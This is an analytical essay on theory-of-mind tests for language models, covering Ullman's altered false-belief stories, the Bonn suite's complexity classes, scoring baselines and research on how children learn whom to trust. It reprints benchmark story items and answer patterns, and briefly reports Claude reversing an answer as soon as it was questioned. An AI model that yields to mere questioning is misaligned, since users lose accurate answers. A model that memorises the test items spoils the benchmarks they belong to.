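To conclude from the word "transparent" that Esther believes the bag contains sweets, a reader must make several inferences that the story may leave out. People can see through the bag, and Esther must look at it to read the label, so she can see the contents too. She recognizes them as sweets and trusts what she sees over the label. A model that skips these inferences can still produce an answer, because the story ends with somebody reading a label.

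In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) wrote the steps of the inference into the story one at a time to find where the model fails. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say what she loves eating. Over 14 such stories, GPT-4 was right in about 20% of runs. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone could see inside. Accuracy rose to 40% when they added that the character looks at the container after reading the label, and to 90% when they added that she looks and recognizes what is inside.

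A longer ending does not explain most of that rise, because GPT-4 scored only 27% when the character recognized what the label said. However, the sentence that worked best almost states that the character knows the contents, which leaves a model little to infer about her. Even with that sentence, GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

### When the wording points to the label

Some transparent versions use unusual containers. Paper bags are rarely transparent, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* uses a shoe box made of see-through cardboard. Ullman's plastic bag is easier to picture.

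A reader may also wonder why the story mentions the label, since people generally expect a narrator to mention things for a reason, and Esther's reading the label hardly matters if she can see the sweets. Hu and colleagues trace this problem to the move from puppet show to text. Someone watching a scene can ignore the label, but a reader is given a sentence about it. In their example, a version of the transparent-bag story adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Both facts are trivial, but a reader who wonders why they are there may decide that Sam has to rely on the label.

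An instruction in the 2024 experiment makes the right answer even less certain. Nickel and colleagues told the models that characters do not automatically see objects or read labels unless the text says so. The sample text they later printed for the transparent class avoids this problem because it says that Esther can see the sweets. Their sample for the preposition class says only that Charlie finds an opaque box and that there are mangoes on it, so a model that took the instruction literally could conclude that he has not noticed the mangoes.

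That may matter for one of the 2024 results, in which Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, did much worse on prepositions than on transparent containers. The authors suspected poor spatial reasoning, but if the full stories resemble the printed samples, the instruction could have produced the same gap.

### From "in" to "on"

When the sweets lie on the bag, the reader has to notice that "in" has changed to "on" and conclude that nothing hides the sweets. The reader also has to see that the label describes what is inside the bag, not the sweets on top of it. A reader who takes the shortcut of treating "on" as "in" gives the classic answer.

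The question has to change along with the story. Ullman, who used this alteration only for the cat story, asked what John thinks the cat is *on*. If a tester still asked what Esther thinks is *in* the bag, "vegetables" would be a good answer, since she has read that on the label. The question about the facts would have no answer, because the story no longer specifies what is in the bag. Kosinski's open-container control would also stop working, because Esther would learn nothing about the top of the bag by looking inside it.

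In the transfer stories, both this change and the transparent containers require one more step. The protagonist was away during the move, so he has to come back, look around and see where the object is now. Ullman's two stories also keep the original line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. In the classic story, that line signals that he is wrong about where the cat is. In Ullman's versions, it can be true even if John sees the cat at once, since he still doesn't know how it got there.

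GPT-3.5 still answered incorrectly when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* has new versions of both stories. In the "on" version, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The story keeps the line about not knowing what happened but drops Ullman's sentence in which the returning character looks around. Every model in the study scored zero on this version. A summary of the reasoning by Claude, Anthropic's model, described the story as a classic false-belief task and identified the key point as Adu not knowing what happened while he was away.

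The paper's explanation is that a reader has to picture the room to see that the change is trivial. The missing sentence may also explain part of the failure, though GPT-3.5 had already failed with that sentence included. People also failed these two alterations in the follow-up to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, so the intended answer is not obvious to everyone.

### A label the character cannot read

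In the uninformative-label class, Charlie finds a box labeled "bananas" but cannot read. When Charlie looks at the label, the model has to remember that he cannot read, infer that he learns nothing from it, and check that he has no other way to know what is in the box. It should then conclude that Charlie has no definite belief about the contents. Answering with either the label or the box's real contents is wrong.

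Ullman was a little less strict. He wrote that his changes should lead Sam to believe that the bag contains popcorn, "or at least, not to believe it contains chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave chocolate a probability of 98%, which is wrong on either reading. But a test that offered only "popcorn" and "chocolate" would have no right option, because an illiterate Sam has no more reason to expect one than the other. Nickel and colleagues avoided this by allowing "unknown" as an answer, presumably the one they wanted here.

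Ullman's second fill-in-the-blank sentence is harder to defend. It says Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating ____. Her delight makes little sense if she has no idea what is in the bag, so a reader might reasonably suppose she guessed from a picture or a familiar wrapper.

The version in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* has the same difficulty. Jake wants to drive to Leiden and comes to a sign pointing left to Leiden and right to Amsterdam, but he cannot read. The model has to say which way he will turn. The story doesn't give enough information to determine this, so a grader has to look at the explanation as well as the answer, as the study did.

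Ullman changed "reads the label" to "looks at the label" because a story in which Sam cannot read but reads the label contradicts itself. He also mentioned other ways to make a label useless, such as turning it away from the character or writing it in a foreign language. Turning it away is probably the clearest, because the character then can't see any pictures on it either.

This class also changes Kosinski's correct-label control. The label is accurate in that scene, but Charlie cannot read it, so he has no belief about the contents there either. If "unknown" is the right answer whenever Charlie has only the label, it is right in four of the 16 scenes, and a model that always named the real contents would answer the other 12 correctly.

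### A label the character should not need

The late-label class tests whether a model accounts for what a character remembers. In the sample from Nickel and colleagues, Charlie filled a box with mangoes yesterday, and the label says "bananas". He presumably remembers what he put in the box, and nothing suggests that anyone has changed the contents, so he should think it holds mangoes despite the label.

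The shortcut is to rely on the last source of information in the story. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5's answers depended strongly on whether the character read the label at the end. He took that effect to an extreme in the story where Sam fills and labels the bag.

A later model made the same mistake and explained it. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes". With its reasoning mode off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label "would override his memory of what he put inside". When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer, pointing out that Jake had only just put the toys there. They gave it partial credit because they thought it could solve the problem, but not reliably. The second answer is weaker evidence than the first because Claude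 took the question as a correction ("You're right to question this!").

These stories also leave a reader wondering why anyone would put a false label on their own box. Jake might be playing a trick or reusing an old box, but neither would change what he believes. A gap in time is a bigger problem, because if Charlie filled the box yesterday, somebody could have emptied it overnight, and a reader who expects a twist may assume this happened.

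The definition of the class is looser than the examples. It covers a protagonist who labeled *or* filled the container, but only filling it guarantees that the protagonist knew the contents. Suppose Esther writes "vegetables" on a closed bag because she wrongly thinks there are vegetables in it. The label then matches her false belief. A protagonist who filled the container can still be wrong about its contents later, as in an ordinary transfer story, where the protagonist puts the object in the first container and somebody else moves it.

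### The person who moved the object

Most of Ullman's alterations add objects or events, which could make a story harder for reasons unrelated to belief. He wanted one that added almost nothing, so he asked about Mark, who moved the cat, instead of John, who was away. The reader has to notice whose belief the question is about, recall that Mark put the cat in the box, and conclude that he still thinks it is there.

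Ullman reasoned that a model that relies too heavily on the classic pattern, in which people look for a thing where it isn't, might give the same answer for both characters. GPT-3.5 did so with near certainty when he asked where Mark *thinks* the cat is. When he asked where Mark will *look* for it, the probabilities were much closer, at 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

One line in the story is easy to misread. Mark and John both leave and come back, and according to the text, they don't know what happened in the room when they were away. For Mark, this means only that he missed anything that happened after he left, but a quick reader could take it to mean that he doesn't know where the cat is.

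*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) used a similar test, in which the character who moves the object always knows where it is, while the other character is either present or absent during the move. Olmo2 13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, wrongly favored the object's first location when the text said what the mover "thinks". Only Pythia 14m, which is about a thousand times smaller, made the same kind of error. Olmo2 13b also favored the first location when the other character had a false belief, as if the mover shared that belief. The error with "thinks" fits Trott and colleagues' earlier finding that the word pushes models towards the first location.

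In a contents story, nobody moves anything, so the writer has to add a character to ask about someone else's belief. The right answer depends on how the writer introduces that person. Somebody who packed Esther's bag knows about the sweets, while somebody who has only seen the label shares her false belief. This class therefore does not always make the belief true, although it does in Ullman's example.

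### When stating the facts is enough

The next table shows how two crude rules would do on the main belief question in each class. The first rule is to always state the facts. The second is to always give the answer from the classic stories, which is either the word on the label or the object's first location.

| Class | What the character should believe | State the facts | Give the classic answer |
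|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | What the label says, or the first location | wrong | right |
| Transparent container | The truth | right | wrong |
| Preposition | The truth | right | wrong |
| Uninformative label | Nothing definite | wrong | wrong |
| Late label, if the character filled the container and nobody changed the contents | The truth | right | wrong |
| Other character's belief, if that character moved the object | The truth | right | wrong |

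In a suite with equal numbers of opaque and transparent stories, each rule would score 50% on this question, and so would a model that guessed between the two words. The average score would therefore not distinguish the two rules from each other or from guessing.

Two models that Nickel and colleagues tested in 2026 come close to this example. When the models answered without writing out any steps, Mixtral's scores correspond to 13 correct answers on 14 unaltered false-belief scenes and one on 14 transparent scenes. The scores of Vicuna, another open-weight model, correspond to three correct answers on 11 unaltered scenes and nine on 13 transparent ones. Each model was right on exactly half of its scenes, but Mixtral was right mostly on the unaltered ones and Vicuna mostly on the transparent ones. The numbers are small, though Mixtral's drop from 13 to one is too large to attribute to chance.

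A similar split appears in results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories in the style of Sally and Anne. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints scores for two early reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions, while QwQ 32B preview scored 27.5% on false-belief questions and 90% on true-belief questions. Their averages are much closer, at 68% and about 59%.

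The mix of classes also affects which rule scores higher. In the Bonn suite, the transparent and preposition classes together have 24 scenes that would test a false belief in the unaltered story, and the unaltered class has 14. Over these 38 scenes, a model that only states the facts would get 24 right, and a model that only gives the classic answer would get 14. Training a model to stop attributing false beliefs altogether could therefore raise its score on this part of the suite.

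A model that just states the facts can still get all 16 scenes of a transparent-bag version right, because the facts are the correct answer to every question. In 2024, Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, solved one of the seven transparent versions completely and none of the unaltered ones, according to scores from Nickel and colleagues. One version is too little to show that Llama 2 was just stating facts, but solving it is no evidence that the model can follow a false belief.

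A fairer test pairs the versions. A model gets credit for the transparent bag only if it also answers correctly for the opaque bag in the same plot. Neither rule would pass such a pair, and a model that guessed between the two words would pass one pair in four.

### Ullman's list and the Bonn list

Ullman wrote eight stories using six kinds of change, two of which he applied to both the popcorn-bag story and the cat story. Researchers at Bonn turned five of the six kinds into complexity classes.

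| Ullman's change | Story he used | Place in the Bonn suite |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container | Popcorn and cat | A class, with all seven plots |
| "In" becomes "on" | Cat | A class, with five plots |
| Character cannot read | Popcorn | A class, with four plots |
| Late label | Popcorn | A class, with all seven plots |
| Question about the mover | Cat | A class about any other character, with all seven plots |
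| Trusted testimony | Popcorn and cat | No class; a control in every version |

In the popcorn version of the last change, before Sam enters the room, a friend tells her that the bag has popcorn in it and to ignore the label. Sam believes her friend, so she should still think the bag contains popcorn when she finds it and reads "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave chocolate a probability of 97%. Ullman admitted that one could invent an excuse for this answer, such as Sam forgetting what her friend said, but he thought it more likely that small, irrelevant changes had caused the error.

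In the cat version, John also has to trust that Mark moved the cat, because Mark only said he would. Ullman found similar errors when John himself asked Mark to move the cat and Mark agreed.

The Bonn tests keep this story as the informed-protagonist control and include it alongside each of the other alterations. In the control for the uninformative-label class, for example, Charlie still cannot read, but he knows what is in the box because somebody has told him.

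Stories about testimony can have flawed wording too. Hu and colleagues discuss one from the set by Shapira and colleagues, in which a hard drive holds audio files "yet, confusingly" is labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and she reads it. Hu and colleagues object that the quoted words express a judgment, where a neutral text would only describe the drive. The story also omits whether the engineer believes her boss, a detail Ullman was careful to include about Sam.

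A model can misread the question itself. In the shoe-box version from *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, a friend has told Jake that the box contains toys. The model must then judge whether it is true or false that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, is delighted to find the box. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 correctly reasoned that Jake knows about the toys and so should not be delighted. But it then treated the statement about his delight as part of the story and answered that it was true.

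Trusted testimony is a control at Bonn, not a class, so the published tables give no separate score for it, although GPT-3.5 failed it as badly as the others. The scenes needed for a separate score already exist. Each version has two scenes in which the question is about an informed character's belief, for a total of 136 across the suite, the same number as for false beliefs.

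## What is tested by hidden changes, distraction, habit, unreliable testimony and feeling?

In Ullman's stories, a character finds out what is in a bag by looking, reading, remembering or listening to a friend. The five classes that Nickel and colleagues added in 2024 mostly depend on what the character already knows or expects, such as how fruit ripens, what a shop sells in its paper bags, or whether a sister tells the truth. The exception is the class that adds unrelated information, where the character reasons as in the unaltered story and the model has to ignore the extra sentences.

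Most of Ullman's changes give the character a true belief, so a model can answer by stating the facts. In the new classes, the character can still be mistaken. The table shows what would have to be true in each example for the character to be mistaken.

| Class | Example | What the character should believe | The belief is false if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic change | Green mangoes ripen in a closed box, and Charlie doesn't know that mangoes do this | The mangoes are green | They have turned red |
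| Unrelated information | Aya finds an old bottle among sweets and popcorn | Whatever the label leads her to expect | The bottle holds something else |
| Induction | Esther's paper bag looks like the ones a shop uses only for sweets | The bag holds sweets | It holds vegetables |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies says that a bottle holds sweet sauce, not spicy sauce | It holds spicy sauce | It holds sweet sauce |
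| Sentiment | Esther's parents give her a present they are sure she will like | It holds truffles, the only sweets she enjoys | It holds licorice |

### Mangoes that ripen in a closed box

Charlie buys a closed box of green mangoes. The narrator explains that green mangoes turn red after a few days and that Charlie does not know this. In an ordinary transfer story, somebody has to move the object while the protagonist is away. Here the mangoes change color on their own inside the closed box, so Charlie could sit beside it all week and still think they are green.

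Nickel and colleagues describe three steps a model must take. It must recognize that Charlie assumes mangoes keep their color, see that he will apply this assumption to the mangoes in his box, and infer that he expects them to be green. To answer the question about the facts, the model must also apply the real rule about ripening and conclude that the mangoes are red.

Charlie can work out the truth without opening the box only if he knows that mangoes ripen and that enough time has passed. He might not know how much time has passed if he had slept through several days with a fever. The next table gives his belief in each of the four cases. The mangoes are actually red in all of them.

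| | He knows that several days have passed | He does not know that several days have passed |
|---|---|---|
| **He knows that green mangoes turn red** | Red | Green |
| **He does not know that green mangoes turn red** | Green | Green |

The published example belongs in the bottom row, so the right answer is "green" whatever Charlie knows about the date. But a model could also get "green" by always naming the state the character last saw the object in, the same rule that solves the Sally-Anne story. This rule fails only in the top left cell, where Charlie knows the truth without having looked or been told. A suite that included this cell would test whether a model understands that people can work things out from general knowledge.

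The 2024 paper is inconsistent about which case it tests. Its abstract describes tasks in which a character knows about an automatic change, but in the example Charlie does not. The two cases can have opposite answers. The true-belief controls may include the case described in the abstract, since the simplest way to make Charlie's belief correct is to have him know about ripening.

A model can also be right about Charlie's belief by accident. If it reads "green" in the first sentence and never updates the color, it will answer "green" both when asked what Charlie believes and when asked the actual color, and only the first answer will be correct. All four models in the 2024 study had their lowest overall score in this class, but that score includes questions about the facts, so it does not show that the models misjudged Charlie's beliefs.

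The phrase "a few days" in the example is vague. If Charlie knows about ripening and bought the box two days ago, he might reasonably expect some mangoes of each color. Most adults know that fruit ripens, so the model has to accept an unusual fact about Charlie over its general knowledge of people. The open-container control still works, because Charlie will believe the mangoes are red once he looks inside, even if he cannot explain why.

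### Extra words and rival answers

In the unrelated-information class, Aya finds a closed bottle that she has never seen before, and she doesn't know what is inside. Next to it are boxes of candy, a bag of popcorn, a spilled box of truffles and some objects she can't identify. The bottle is brownish clay with a flower pattern and looks ancient, and Aya considers giving it to a museum. The added details shouldn't affect the answer, so the model has to find the few sentences that bear on Aya's belief and reason as it would in the unaltered story. In 2026 Nickel and colleagues described this as simple filtering of noisy information.

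Extra sentences can make a story harder for the model in two ways. They make the story longer, which could make the important sentences harder to find or use. They can also mention something that the model might mistake for the answer. The Aya story does both, so a lower score would not show which was the cause.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tries to separate the effect of misleading text from the effect of prompt length. Models had to answer a question from one useful passage among many useless ones. Some useless passages only repeated a filler line ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."), while others were relevant enough to the question to mislead. All the passages were about the same length, so the researchers could replace filler with misleading passages without making the prompt longer.

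*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) suggests that a rival answer can greatly reduce accuracy when it is easily confused with the right one. A model had to retrieve a code from a text that also contained 50 distractors. Codes with clearly different names, such as "backup code", did no harm. When one of the 50 distractors was easy to confuse with the right code, accuracy fell by about a third, and with two it fell by about two thirds. Each setting had only 15 trials, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but text length can't easily explain the drop, since the number of distractors stayed the same.

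*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that reason before answering. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not make them write more. The paper's explanation is that the models spend time checking whether similar-looking material is useful.

There is also evidence that length matters by itself. According to *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred added tokens (words or pieces of words) can shorten the reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 18% on average, and a longer addition shortens it by half. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) also found that irrelevant text does more harm on harder problems. On problems that took five steps, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy on individual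 steps fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen. More statements also make a problem longer, so this drop could come from either the distraction or the added length.

Length probably matters little in Aya's case, because the irrelevant details add fewer than 60 words to the published passage. The candy, popcorn and truffles are also weak distractors. The two possible answers are apparently sweet sauce and spicy sauce, and few people would expect to find popcorn in a bottle. Nickel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models almost never gave an answer other than the two intended ones, so the models can rarely have named the objects around the bottle. At most, the candy may have made some models more likely to answer "sweet".

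A stronger distractor would be a second bottle on the same shelf, labeled "spicy sauce". A tester could then compare three versions of the story: the short one, one with 60 extra words about flowers and clay, and one with 60 extra words that mention the second bottle. If the score drops in both long versions, length is the likely cause. If it drops only in the version with the second bottle, the model is confusing one bottle with the other.

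Some of Aya's details may also matter. People often guess what a container holds from its surroundings, and someone who thinks a bottle belongs in a museum may not believe it holds sweet sauce, despite the label. The test would mark a model wrong for answering "unknown" for this reason, even though the reasoning is fairly sensible.

### A bag that always holds sweets

In the induction class, Esther finds an opaque paper bag in her parents' kitchen cabinet. She doesn't know what is in it, but she thinks that it looks exactly like the bags in which the local supermarket sells sweets, and that the shop uses them for nothing else. She should therefore expect sweets, even if the bag holds vegetables.

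To predict that Esther expects sweets, a model has to infer that she recognizes the kind of bag, that in her experience this kind always holds sweets, and that she applies the pattern to a bag she has not opened. Esther herself must know the pattern, because if only the narrator knew how the shop uses its bags, she would have no reason to expect sweets.

The induction class is closer to the original Smarties test than the labeled bags are. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman describes the classic test with a crayon box that turns out to hold Smarties. Another person will expect crayons because crayon boxes usually hold crayons. Kosinski's stories replaced this expectation with a written label, which allows a model to pass by repeating the word on it. If the bag in the induction class has no label, a model can't do that, but it could still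 pass by repeating "sweets", the only food in the sentence about Esther's thoughts.

The short version that Nickel and colleagues printed in 2026 makes this worse. In it, Esther *assumes* that the bag contains sweets because it always does, so a model doesn't need to infer her belief.

The answer becomes much less clear if the bag also has a label that reads "vegetables". Esther then has two conflicting sources, and a reasonable person would weigh them. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 such bags in people's kitchens hold sweets, the other 100 hold vegetables, and 95% of labels are right. Then 45 bags of sweets and 95 bags of vegetables are labeled "vegetables". The chance that a bag with that label holds vegetables is 95 out of 140, or 68%, so Esther should believe the label. If only 80% of labels are right, the numbers become 180 and 80, and she should expect sweets despite the label, with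 a probability of 69%.

The story gives no such numbers, but it contains clues. The rule is about what the supermarket does with its bags, and this bag is in her parents' kitchen, where somebody could easily have reused it. A handwritten "vegetables" would suggest that somebody did. But a reader who takes "for nothing else" literally may conclude that no label could change Esther's mind. A fair version should leave out the label or explain why Esther prefers one source to the other. Otherwise the annotators should accept both answers, which their system of sets allows.

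The class has six versions but only four contents plots exist, so at least two versions must come from transfer stories. In a transfer story, the pattern might be about a place. For example, if a father has always put the keys back on the same hook, his daughter would look for them there, even though he left them in his coat today. She could be right or wrong about where they are without having seen him put them away.

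### What a known liar tells the listener

The example of untrustworthy testimony seems to use Aya's bottle again. Her sister tells her that the bottle holds sweet sauce, not spicy sauce. Aya knows that her sister loves to play tricks on her and that "usually the opposite of what she says is true", so she should expect spicy sauce.

Nickel and colleagues (2024) define the class as a twist on the informed-protagonist control in which the protagonist does not trust the person who informs her. That definition would not be enough to give the answer that the sauce is spicy, because distrust alone would leave Aya knowing no more about the contents than before. To reach that answer, she must also think that her sister knows what is in the bottle, that her sister tends to say the opposite of the truth and not just anything, and that there are only two possibilities.

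Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows the difference between a reliable liar and a random one. Aya starts with the odds that the sauce is spicy and not sweet. She multiplies them by how likely her sister would be to say "sweet" if the sauce were spicy, divided by how likely she would be to say it if the sauce were sweet:

odds after the statement = odds before × P("sweet" if spicy) ÷ P("sweet" if sweet)

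Suppose Aya initially thinks the two sauces are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. If her sister is wrong 90% of the time, she says "sweet" in 90% of cases when the sauce is spicy and in 10% of cases when it is sweet. After hearing "sweet", Aya should put the odds of spicy to sweet at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, which makes spicy sauce 90% likely. If her sister is wrong half the time, she is equally likely to say "sweet" in both cases, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and Aya learns nothing about the sauce.

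Other evidence changes the result. In the right-hand column of the table, Aya has first read a "sweet sauce" label, and she thinks such labels are right 90% of the time.

| How often the sister is wrong | Chance of spicy sauce, with no other evidence | Chance of spicy sauce, after a label that says "sweet sauce" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

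A sister who is wrong 90% of the time exactly cancels a label that is right 90% of the time, so a story that contains both needs to make clear which one Aya relies on.

The number of possible answers also matters. Suppose the bottle could hold any of ten sauces, all equally likely, and the sister names the wrong one 90% of the time, choosing at random among the other nine. Someone guessing at random among the ten would also be wrong 90% of the time, so Aya learns nothing from her sister's statement. The words "and not spicy sauce" in the example are easy to overlook, but they reduce the possibilities to two, which lets Aya learn from what her sister says even though it is usually false.

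Aya is mistaken only if the sauce is sweet, which means that her sister is telling the truth for once. This fits the 2026 description of the class, in which a known trickster gives misleading information, because a true statement can mislead someone who expects a lie. Her sister could do this on purpose, and if Aya suspected such a double bluff, she might go back to believing her. But Aya has a reason not to, because "usually" describes how often her sister has been wrong, not what her sister is planning today.

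This class detects models that treat whatever a character hears as what the character believes. That rule works in Kosinski's stories, where the informant is always trusted. But a model could pass this class by picking the other word whenever the speaker is a trickster. A version in which the sister guesses at random would reveal this shortcut, since Aya would then have no reason to prefer either sauce. The informed-protagonist control also helps if someone Aya trusts tells her the contents, because the model then has to track who said what.

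People sometimes take an unreliable speaker's claim as evidence for the opposite, rather than just ignoring it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compared two mathematical models of trust. In one, the worst possible source is no better than a coin flip, so listeners should disregard it. In the other, a source can be "anti-reliable", so listeners should take its statements as evidence for the opposite. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing a claim was, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. They then rated it again after learning who had made it, for example a nurse or a drug addict.

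Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. In a second experiment with a different group, the rise was 2.23 and the fall was 1.73. This supports the view that adults treat some speakers as anti-reliable, even when nobody has told them that the speaker usually lies. But finding a claim somewhat less convincing is much weaker than being 90% sure of the opposite. The story about the sister requires that stronger conclusion and gives a stronger reason for it.

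### How children learn to distrust a speaker

Children face Aya's problem when they play a hiding game against a liar. Suppose a coin is in one of two boxes and an untrustworthy puppet says it is in the red one. A child who ignores the puppet has to guess, while a child who treats the statement as false will look in the other box. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, used this difference to test when children understand what it means for a statement to be false.

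When an experimenter said that the coin was not in a certain box, 11 of 13 two-year-olds chose the other one. But when a puppet named a box and the experimenter said that this was not true, 10 of the 13 still chose the puppet's box, while 23 of 32 three-year-olds chose the other one. In a later study, three-year-olds found the right box in 86% of trials after the experimenter said that the puppet was mistaken, but only 22% of their answers on standard false-belief tests were correct. Three-year-olds therefore seem to understand falsehood before they can pass the Sally-Anne test.

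In those games an adult told the children which statement was false. Children take longer to learn to work this out from what they know about the speaker, as Aya does. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that children didn't understand until age four that a statement by somebody described as a liar was false. When children heard only that the speaker meant to deceive them, they began to recognize the lie at around four and kept improving through the fifth and sixth years.

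In *Gullible's travel*, Mascaro and Morin (2014) describe a game in which a "tricky" adult pointed to an empty bowl ten times in a row while a sticker lay under the other bowl. The children saw each time that the adult had misled them, but the youngest still did not learn to choose the other bowl. Mascaro and Morin argue that these children have the necessary concepts but are very trusting, perhaps because they depend on a few caregivers for most of what they know.

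Young children do better when two speakers disagree. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the usual experiment, in which one person names familiar objects correctly and another names them wrongly. Preschoolers then prefer to learn new words from the person who was right. But to do this, a child only has to ignore the bad informant. Aya has no better informant, so she has to draw a conclusion from the lie itself.

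She also has to judge how often her sister lies, which is hard for young children. In *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, children of five and over could tell which of two informants made the smaller errors, but there was no evidence that four-year-olds could. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, found that four- and five-year-olds preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. When the confident speaker had been wrong before and the hesitant one right, the older children were more likely to side with the hesitant one. According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, at around five children begin to mistrust people who gain from misleading them, such as opponents in a game. Aya's story supplies both a motive for lying and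 a track record, so a right answer does not show which a model used.

A correct choice may not mean that a child distrusts the deceiver. In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2019), a "mean" puppet put a paper marker on the empty box in ten trials. By the last two trials, three- and four-year-olds chose the marked box only 16% of the time. Then a "nice" puppet, which the experimenter said wanted to help them, used the same marker. The children should now have chosen the marked box, but they did so only 20% of the time. They had apparently learned that the marker meant "empty".

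A language model could do something similar with the sister's statement, treating "sweet" as a code for "spicy" without considering why she says it. If the sister always lies, this gives the same answers as considering her reasons. Mascaro and Sperber's solution of keeping the words the same and changing the speaker would work for a model too. If an honest brother tells Aya that the bottle holds sweet sauce, she should believe him.

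### From "they are sure she will like it" to "truffles"

In the gift-box story, the card on Esther's present does not name the contents. It says only who sent it, her parents, and how sure they are that she will like it. Esther has to work out the rest:

1. Her parents chose the present, so they know what is in the box.
2. They are sure she will like it, so they must think it suits her taste.
3. She has told them that she enjoys chocolate truffles and no other sweets or cookies, not even licorice. She can assume that they remember.
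4. When she shook the box, she could tell that it held small pieces, like truffles or licorice.
5. Of these two, only truffles are something her parents could be sure she would like, so she believes that the box holds truffles.

The present really holds licorice. To predict Esther's mistake, a model has to follow what she believes about her parents' beliefs about her taste. It can't just repeat a label, because the card doesn't name the contents. But it could ignore the parents and name whatever Esther likes. Changing the sender would show whether it had done this. If the present came from a stranger who was equally sure that she would like it, Esther would have little reason to expect truffles.

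The annotators may have recorded Esther's belief one sentence too late. They changed it to "truffles" only after the card's message, at the sentence where the reader learns what she had once told her parents. But Esther already knew this when she read the card, so a model that went back and gave her the belief at that point would arguably be more accurate than the annotation.

The answer is not certain either. Esther told her parents which *sweets* she likes, but beads or toy bricks are also small and would rattle, so "unknown" is a defensible answer unless the reader takes "truffles or licorice" as a complete list. The story also needs an explanation for the licorice, since parents who know their daughter dislikes it would hardly be sure she would enjoy it. They may have forgotten what she told them or picked up the wrong box. Neither explanation would change what Esther believes, but a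 reader might start looking for the reason and lose track of the question.

The class that Nickel and colleagues call "conclusion from sentiment" doesn't test whether a model can recognize emotions, though the name could suggest that. The narrator states plainly what Esther likes and how sure her parents are. A program that classified the card's message as positive or negative would output "positive", which doesn't help it choose between truffles and licorice.

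Psychologists test emotion recognition and false-belief understanding separately. In *A new approach to assessment for young children referred by education professionals*, children saw 40 faces and said whether each was happy, sad, fearful, angry or neutral. The false-belief tests were a different task, and one of them connected a character's belief with a feeling. *Calculated Feelings* reports that children recognize happy and sad faces at three, and anger, fear and surprise at five.

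Surprise is the emotion whose recognition is easiest to confuse with reasoning about beliefs, because people are surprised when a belief turns out to be wrong. *Expecting the Unexpected* found that infants change their own expectations when they see an adult look surprised. The experiment could not show whether the infants understood that the adult had expected something else or had just learned that surprised faces go with odd events. According to *When Success Is Surprising*, by about age five children can connect a person's surprise with what that person believed and use it to infer facts about the world.

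Esther's story requires this more advanced kind of inference, but the inference starts from a liking that the narrator states. A model could therefore do well on the story and still be poor at noticing feelings that nobody mentions.

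## How should answers be scored, and how many scenes does a class need?

In 2024, Nickel and colleagues scored models' answers to the 1,088 Bonn scenes in two ways. Turn accuracy is the share of scenes that a model answers correctly. Goal accuracy is the share of versions in which it answers all 16 scenes correctly. The same answers can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that gets 15 of the 16 scenes right in every version has a turn accuracy of 94% and a goal accuracy of zero.

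Both totals depend on how a program recognizes a right answer. Kosinski scored each completion by the first word that named one of the two foods, so GPT-4 got the point when it completed the sentence about the bag's contents with "popcorn, not chocolate as the label had indicated". The Bonn program first extracts the answer, then accepts it if it includes the right word and leaves out the wrong one. It would reject "popcorn, not chocolate" if it extracted the whole phrase. The Bonn group made this less likely by asking for the answer in a fixed format.

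### Why 50% is the wrong baseline

The 2024 paper compares turn accuracy with a coin toss between the two key words, which would score 50%. But some rules that make no use of anybody's beliefs score far more than 50%. The table shows four of these rules applied to the story of Esther and her bag of sweets labeled "vegetables".

| Rule | Opaque bag, all 16 scenes | Opaque bag, 2 false-belief scenes | Transparent bag, all 16 scenes | Transparent bag, 2 false-belief scenes |
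|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 8 on average | 1 on average | 8 on average | 1 on average |
| Always state the facts | 14 | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Always repeat the label | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
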